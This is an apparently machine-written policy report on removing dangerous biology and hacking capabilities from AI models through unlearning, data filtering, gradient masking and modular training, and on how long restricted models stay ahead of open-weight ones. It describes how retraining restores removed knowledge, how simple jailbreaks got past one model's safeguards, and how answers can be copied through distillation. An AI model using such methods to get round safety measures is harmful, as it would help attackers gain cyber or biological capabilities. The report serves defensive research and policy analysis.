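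damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the old weights stay as they are. When α and β are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. More damage makes the removed knowledge harder to restore, but repairing the network then takes more computation.

At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model was as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch without the unwanted material, and the treatment took 60% to 80% as much computation as that training. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a developer to sort all of it. The method still takes a lot of computation, though. If the same share applied to OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which cost an estimated $4.2 million to train, UNDO would cost about $2.5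 million to $3.4 million.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion weights, to remove the biology and hacking knowledge tested by Li and colleagues' benchmark. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between preventing restoration and preserving general performance. The team suspects that it did too little distillation, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the experiment with far more computation.

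### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

A model can lose a fact, such as the year of an event, without losing much else, but a skill such as writing exploits consists largely of other skills. To exploit a memory error, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, trace where the data goes and write a test that triggers the fault. A programmer fixing the error does the same things. Only the last step, turning the fault into control of the machine, is specific to attack, and penetration testers do even that routinely.

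Removing every skill a model could use in cyberattacks would also make it bad at programming. If a developer removed only the skills specific to attacks, the model would still have most of what an attacker needs, so retraining it might not take long. Better unlearning methods cannot fully solve this problem, because programming and cyberattacks require many of the same skills.

The measured losses fit this explanation. RMU preserved Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and introductory computer security fell sharply. These are the subjects closest to the dangerous material and the ones vaccine researchers and security staff need most. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU changing activations without distinguishing what each part represents, which also disturbs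 useful knowledge stored in the same place. More selective methods may reduce this damage, but only where the model represents harmful and harmless abilities separately. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Skills are also harder to test. Deeb and Roger needed facts that reveal nothing about each other, so they removed skill-based questions from the benchmark. They point out that coding ability is hard to divide this way, because practising one programming task improves performance on others. If a model's coding improved after such a test, researchers could not tell whether it had recovered an old skill or learned a new one.

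Lee and colleagues came closest to removing a skill when they made a small model unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. With the best method, the model scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. With RMU, it scored 6.8% and 62%. The experiment suggests that unlearning can separate related skills when examples of each are easy to tell apart. Arithmetic problems are easy to sort by operation, but code is harder to sort by purpose because the same piece of code can be used for a repair or an attack.

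The multiple-choice questions on hacking are weak evidence of whether unlearning would stop an attack, because they test knowledge of tools and techniques and include only very simple exploit-writing. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was mostly because it handled tools and time poorly. An attacker's model can look up missing facts online, but that won't enable it to keep a long task on track.

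Biology has more specific facts that a developer might remove, such as how to rebuild a particular virus. But beginners most need the ability to diagnose a failed experiment, which is common to all laboratory work. Unlearning may remove some of the information an attacker needs while leaving that skill in place.

### Where removal could still help

Unlearning is more promising for hosted models, where attackers cannot freely change the weights. An attacker who gets past the filters with a jailbreak gains less if the model cannot easily use its dangerous knowledge. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users the original. Anthropic now divides access in a similar way between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, but it uses filters around the same weights instead of unlearning. If the public version were unlearned, someone who stole its weights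 would not also get Mythos, although they could try to restore the missing knowledge by retraining. But the developer would have to maintain two sets of weights, and the public version would be worse at related harmless work.

Distillation offers the best case for going further and publishing the weights. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If they first trained the large model to unlearn dangerous knowledge, the small one might never acquire it, and the extra cost would be small. The developer could keep the original large model for vetted users. Small experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the distilled model could be almost as hard to retrain on the dangerous subject as a model that had never learned it.

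For now, the case against relying on removal is stronger, especially for hacking. Outside researchers have defeated RMU, circuit breakers and TAR by retraining the models, often with few resources, and TAR's partial resistance made the model much less useful. Distillation has not yet shown its full benefit on a realistic task, and exploit writing may be too closely tied to ordinary programming for any method to separate them. Even in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the goal of distillation is to match a model that was never trained on the unwanted material.

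## Can a dangerous capability be left out by choosing the training data?

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Korean was hardest to teach to a model that had never seen any, because that model had nothing to recover. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that, here too, the model has nothing to recover. This has worked well for biology in research models with 6.9 billion weights, which resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. It has worked less well for hacking, since Kimi K3.1 Pro could still solve 81% of the tasks in a test of exploit-writing after Moonshot removed security material from its later training.

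### Filtering biology out of the training data

Earlier public studies of filtering used models with fewer than 2 billion weights. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, a team that included the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained larger models from scratch. To filter the training data, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched all the training data for those terms and kept documents with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, without further checks. A small classifier examined the rest and removed those it rated as dangerous. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

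All the models had the same design, and the team trained each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they used a "strong" filter that dropped every document with at least two listed terms, about 8.4% of the main training data, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter was just as strict for the main data and used the classifier only in the last phase, on 50 billion tokens of selected text.

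Strict filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents could save the useful text around those passages.

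O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from Li and colleagues' benchmark, but found that a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test, in which the model rates each answer separately so that it cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected with circuit breakers. The team found no loss of ability outside biology.

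The larger difference appeared when the team attacked the models:

| Attack | Filtered models | Models with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance |
| Retraining on text about biological threats | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Failed far sooner |
| Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text | No change | Protection soon disappeared |
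| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Retraining, then a passage containing the answer | Answered well | Answered well |

The difference between the two methods is clearest after retraining on unrelated text, which restored knowledge that was still in the weights of the models with circuit breakers. The filtered models had little knowledge to restore. Combining the two defences gave the best protection overall, but this too failed against the last attack in the table.

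The resistance is large compared with earlier defences but small in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost less than $150 even at $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands, and expect the main obstacle to be specialist data. They point out that Li and colleagues' datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum includes test questions an attacker wouldn't need, and some of the relevant text is in published papers.

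The models were also weak by current standards. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it answered about half of the original biology questions correctly, so there was much less knowledge for filtering to remove than there would be in a leading model.

### Training against the missing subject

A developer could go further and train the model to be wrong about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write subtly false and obviously false versions of the biology documents, then added them to the last phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions, even though its facts were false.

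Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler method. They trained a model on filtered data and, between ordinary training steps, adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make it match a model trained on unfiltered data. For a model with 1 billion weights, the attacker needed over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. This is the right quantity to increase if data is an attacker's main obstacle. But the experiment suppressed medical knowledge in general, which most developers would want to keep, so it does not show whether the method can suppress only a narrow, dangerous part of medicine.

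### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering limits what a model knows, but a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, which shows that they could still read and use facts they lacked.

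The team argues that this gives an attacker limited help, since anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. That is convincing for a single fact in a clear abstract, but less so for a beginner who needs a model to explain a pile of technical papers, compare them and turn them into a plan. Current models can search the web and do much of this work unaided. Filtering therefore helps most when information is hard to find, and least when it is easy to find but hard to apply.

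The same weakness could be an advantage for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is logged in. The public and restricted versions would then share the same weights, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do, but the sensitive facts would be stored separately, so stealing the weights would not expose them.

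### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the reduction had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing requests. If the missing data had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two performed about equally well.

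This result is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' because a model needs only some of the documents that mention a fact in order to learn it. Suppose a filter removes each of those documents independently. The chance that none is left is:

chance that no copy survives = (share removed)^(number of documents)

If a fact appears in 20 documents, removing half of the training dataset at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of removing all 20. Removing 98% of the dataset raises that chance to 67%. For a fact that appears in only two documents, the chances are 25% and 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because real filters tend to miss similar documents together, such as those in a language the filter handles badly. But they show why halving a dataset may have almost no effect on common knowledge, while a thorough filter can remove much of the rare knowledge.

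The gpt-oss comparison was also less precise than the one by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models that differed only in their data. Other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which are separate models, could have hidden a small effect. The comparison also tested only the halving, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's filter for hazardous text was useless.

Wallace and colleagues also draw the more hopeful conclusion that, since removing half of the biology data made no visible difference, an attacker might gain little by adding it back. This is plausible, but it is not very reassuring if the reason is that gpt-oss had already learned most of what it could from the data.

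### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material

Moonshot made the same kind of comparison for hacking, on a much more capable model. While extending the training of Kimi K3, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material mixed into the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage of training on selected text that comes before reinforcement learning.

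Moonshot, which says it does not want its open weights to push hacking ability past the existing frontier, removed both. It kept the general coding tasks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. It then gave the released model and a version trained without the cuts the same in-house test. In each task, the model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to write an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses, with the software's defences switched on. Constantin gives the scores for other models too:

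| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the extra training raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, a gain of 57.2 percentage points. With the cuts, the score reached 81.0%, which is 9.5 points lower, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain. The other five-sixths came from training that Moonshot considered general. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

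Which of these measures matters more depends on the attack. If an intruder needs three different exploits in a row and each works at the rate in the test, the chain succeeds 74% of the time with the uncut version and 53% with the released one. But the cuts hinder an attacker who can retry much less. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a fourth attempt would bring the released model to 89%, and a fifth to 94%. Some tasks are harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than this. Still, for someone working on a private copy of a program, the cuts probably slow the attack more than they lower its chance of success.

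Without the cuts, the released model would have scored just above DeepSeek's on this test instead of just below. By this measure, K3.1 Pro added little to what people could already download, although its score was still high. It also performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Moonshot has not published its test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. No one appears to have published an attempt to train the missing ability back into the released model either. If a day's retraining could reverse the 9.5-point loss, the loss would offer little protection. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so retraining a model built on it takes hardware that few people have. But an attacker with that hardware would have plenty of training material, because descriptions of past flaws are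 public. Exploit-writing is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works.

### Confining a capability to removable parts

A developer that uses filtering to make both a full version and a reduced public version must train a model twice, and the public version will learn from any dangerous documents the filter misses. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by training one network on all the data and controlling where it stores the dangerous knowledge.

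The gradient is the full set of values that the training program uses to adjust the weights after an error. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, blocks some of the changes depending on the subject of the text. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each change. The mask is 1 if text on that subject may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The original method blocks the signal partway through the network, which also disturbs the changes to other weights and lets some dangerous knowledge through. Selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, calculates the whole gradient normally and then sets parts of it to zero. It reserves a small share of each layer for the dangerous subject and treats text in three ways:

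- Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text can change all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to make the reduced version, and keeps a copy of the full one.

Deleting reserved weights works better than filtering when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its ability in Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.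 The method probably worked because the labelled Spanish had already trained the reserved weights to predict Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too.

The team then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its biology. They measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed |
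|---|---|
| RMU, the unlearning method | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was as durable as the stricter filter and kept more neighbouring knowledge, but it needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. The team could measure only how well the models predicted biology text, because the models were too small to be tested on Li and colleagues' questions about dangerous knowledge.

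### Larger models and existing ones

Two 2026 papers address some of these limits. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive subject to a large core that always stays on. They trained an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can turn on any combination of modules. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject's data, and one training run replaced five. A hosted service could switch on the virology module for a vetted vaccine laboratory, while a developer could delete it before publishing the weights.

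Their method, GRAM, also resisted retraining better than unlearning did. But the retraining attack used only about 0.5 million tokens, around one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited attacker, and they expect more data to partly restore the capability.

They also trained models of different sizes, up to 5 billion weights. On the removed subjects, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, and GRAM showed the same pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result by Rathi and Radford for text models with up to 1.8 billion weights. This suggests that filtering keeps working as models grow. But Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so the documents a filter misses may matter more. Both can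 be true, since a larger model can lose more when the data is fully removed and still learn more from whatever is left. The models in these experiments are all much smaller than Kimi K3.

Training from scratch does not help a developer that already has a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method meant to move dangerous knowledge after training. It was used on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains the router to send dangerous text to them. Only the new experts learn from that text, while the old ones are trained on general text and gradually lose the dangerous knowledge. REX then deletes the new experts and uses a light form of RMU to suppress any dangerous knowledge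 that remains.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, the scores on Li and colleagues' questions were as follows, with guessing at 25%:

| Version | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 57.6% |
| REX with the new experts | 80.8% | 46.5% |
| REX without them | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| REX without them, after further ordinary training | 42.8% | 27.3% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 27.5% |
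| RMU alone, after the same training | 78.3% | 40.6% |

Putting the new experts back raised the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so most of the knowledge was in parts that the developer could keep for vetted users. Removing biology lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 82.4% to 77.2%, and much of that loss was in biology and health.

The last rows of the table are weaker evidence about attackers than they seem. For the further training, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, trained the whole model and then deleted them again, so any dangerous knowledge in the training text could go into the experts they were about to remove. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so retraining would change the remaining weights. The training text also left out the life sciences. The comparison shows that a developer can keep improving such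 a model without restoring the dangerous knowledge, but an attacker would be trying to restore it. Even under these conditions, the biology score of another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

### Rare facts and general skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They say it has not reliably prevented tendencies such as writing toxic text, which need no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

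Filtering suits much of dangerous biology, because a model is unlikely to work out the properties of a particular virus from general reading, and few documents contain them. It may suit specialised biological models even better. Their data comes labelled by species, and sorting viruses by the organisms they infect is much easier than sorting web pages by how dangerous they are. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

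Hacking ability is different because a model can acquire much of it by learning to program. The Kimi comparison is the best evidence for this, since most of the improvement in exploit-writing remained after Moonshot removed the security material. It isn't conclusive, because Moonshot may have missed some of that material and K3 had already learned about security before the cuts began. A model trained from the start without any security data might do much worse, but nobody has published a test of this on a model as capable as K3.1 Pro.

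In the REX results, deleting the new experts brought Qwen3.5's score on hacking questions close to guessing, with little effect on general knowledge. Those questions mostly test facts, though, which may be as easy to separate as facts about viruses even if the ability to write an exploit is not. An attacker can also restore the missing facts by giving the model a manual or a description of the flaw, as Moonshot's own test did with its hints.

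Tse and colleagues rank filtering training data among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but note that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which capabilities. A developer can make a reasonable guess for biology and remove documents on the most dangerous subjects. Hacking ability, however, may depend most on ordinary code, which a coding model has to be trained on.

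## How long does restriction keep a capability out of public hands?

Nobody has yet shown how to build a strong coding model that cannot hack, so developers mostly restrict who can use its hacking capabilities. The restriction works until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, which by most estimates took four to seven months in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations in June. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks in a British government test.

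### Counting the months

To measure the lag, testers give open-weight and closed models the same tasks and look for the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with a similar score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest require over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On AISI's cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2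 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

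In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that combines scores from different hacking tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index at the time, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

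Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of dates. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in August. The lag would be four to five months if Epoch counted from release to release, as AISI does. AISI's method measures how long a capability stayed restricted, while Epoch's measures how old the best downloadable model's capabilities are on a given day, a figure that keeps rising until someone publishes a better model.

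The lag also varies with the skill. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models both on hacking and on all skills together, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the group's own estimates:

| Tester | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | All skills tested | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
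| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This figure compares countries, though people sometimes quote it as the lag of open models.

Estimates of the delay also depend on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once the leading models score close to 100%, an open model can match them on the test while remaining well behind on harder work.

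All these figures measure past lags. A four-month lag in June means that open models had by then reached the frontier level of February. It doesn't show when they will reach the frontier level of June, and AISI cautioned in July that open models might not repeat the jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Kimi K3 and rivals with their filters off

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July seemed to justify that caution. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step company attack, against 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further behind than it appears from the step counts. K3 also completed none of the 41 Chrome exploits, against an average of 20.

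To measure the most that each model could do, UK AISI and CAISI rightly switched off the filters on the US models for this comparison. The versions that K3 trailed were therefore available only to testers and vetted users.

Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every run on the same Chrome tasks. An attacker who lacked vetted access and couldn't get past those filters would have got more help from K3, a weaker model whose safeguards blocked none of this work. For hacking, the best open-weight model can therefore be the most useful one available to the public, even if it is months behind the best restricted models.

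Other testers also found open models improving quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, though K3 had no verified success on Irregular's hardest set of tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that by October, GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

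Anthropic treated GLM-5.3 as the end of its head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the models Anthropic had expected when it restricted Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after the announcement. GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so it was close but probably not equal. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in such a finding, but Epoch researchers who later used GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers met no refusals.

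### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which had stronger security than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the design and the scores:

| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
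| Doing Life | A small company network with live antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | Full attack in 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 of 23 on average | Full attack in 2 of 10 attempts; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | A harder version with patched machines; the model starts outside with no password and one vulnerable website to aim at | Full attack in 1 of 10 attempts | No full attack; step 21 of 23 at best |
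| Zero Energy | A network with no planted route and no known way in | No full attack in 12 attempts | No full attack in 12 attempts |

AISI gave Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro the same hacking tools and no internet connection. It disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it through its API. K3.1 Pro refused no requests, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or retrain it. The model caught up even though Moonshot had left hacking material out of its later training.

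There were too few attempts to tell which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Faisal notes that AISI does not rule out modest differences. The results are stronger evidence of what K3.1 Pro can do, since even one complete attack shows that it has the ability.

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that a successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The $42 excludes failed attempts. If those cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which are still small sums for a criminal group. A lag measured in months does not account for price. In AISI's July tests, a long run on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19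 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the ranges, but its user could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

The ranges were easier than a real network because nobody was defending them, alarms had no consequences, and AISI had planted a route through both versions of Doing Life. None of the ranges used cloud services. AISI also did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been far behind in July, so K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos 5 at working through a company network without matching it at breaking a well-defended browser.

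### When a restricted skill can be downloaded

K3.1 Pro became available as a service about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released in November, nearly five months after Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos 5 now withholds little capability from attackers for attacks like those on the Doing Life ranges, so a jailbreak adds less risk. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do only what K3.1 Pro does on request would score zero for capability gain, and therefore zero overall. Fable's filters still interrupt legitimate users as often as before, but they now provide less benefit.

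Even after the weights are published, few people own enough hardware to run a model of K3.1 Pro's size, so everyone else has to rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor them. This obstacle is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large models, broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if AISI's lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight equivalent would arrive roughly between January and April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier models in 2027. Restricting a model therefore keeps a given level of skill out of public hands for a few months, and a developer has to keep restricting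 newer models to keep any capability scarce.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had already made it irrelevant who should have Mythos. K3's failure on the Chrome exploits a month later showed that this was premature. But open models eventually make each restriction irrelevant, and by November this had largely happened for network attacks at the level of Mythos 5.

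### Copied answers and stolen weights

A rival can shorten the lag by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The rival's model learns from these answers how to solve problems that the original developer had to work out through expensive training. The rival needs only one or more accounts to collect the answers, not access to the stronger model's weights.

The public evidence that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of US models is mostly accusation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios' request for comment. In July, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. Fable 5 had been public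 for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, and Anthropic had suspended it for part of that time. That is long enough to gather answers for a late stage of training, but hardly long enough for distillation to account for the whole model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that, if Moonshot did copy Fable, K3 could match Western models on general tests but lag at exploits because Anthropic's filters had blocked the hacking answers Moonshot would have needed to copy. On this account, the filters on a public version also protect the restricted version from being copied.

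The explanation fits K3's results, but so does the simpler one that Moonshot had not yet trained K3 much on hacking. K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within three months, which is evidence against expecting such a gap to give long protection. Moonshot attributes most of the improvement to general training, and distilled answers about ordinary programming, which no filter blocks, could also have contributed. Filters may delay the copying of hacking skill, but a rival that copies the underlying programming skill has most of what it needs to develop hacking skill itself.

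Theft can eliminate the lag. In April 2026, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to its partners, unauthorised users gained access to the model, according to the newsletter Signals' *Issue #5* (2026). Because they reached it through a service, Anthropic could revoke their access. It could not do so if a state stole the weights, a risk Anthropic acknowledged for Mythos 5.

A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. One well-funded attacker would then have the full capability without the public having it, and the theft would not affect any measurement of the lag, because testers compare only models that developers have released. The lag of four to seven months therefore describes when ordinary attackers can expect a capability, but it is a poor guide to when the most capable governments have it.

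### A period for defenders to prepare

If restriction delays public access to a capability by only months, its value depends on how people use that time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

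Toner argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. Regulators can focus on a few huge computing centres if they only want to control frontier models. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, since a model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains just as dangerous after better models appear. To deny people that level permanently, a government would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under scrutiny.

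The length of the buffer depends on two dates:

buffer = date a capability becomes widely available − date defenders can see it coming

Developers can move the later date by holding back their newest models. Z.AI did this on a small scale in its staged release of GLM-5.3, withholding the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Better testing moves the earlier date, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

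Others made similar arguments before and after Toner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called for more work on adaptation to complement changes to what models can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute published an argument that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. This is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but it doesn't justify giving up the months that restriction provides, and Toner supports short delays to gain that time.

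The main difficulty is that an attacker can switch to a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need a year to replace old equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer may prove too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something close to this happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot published the model's weights in the summer, and by October Moonshot's further training had more than doubled its score at writing exploits. Another group with enough hardware could have tried the same with its own copy.

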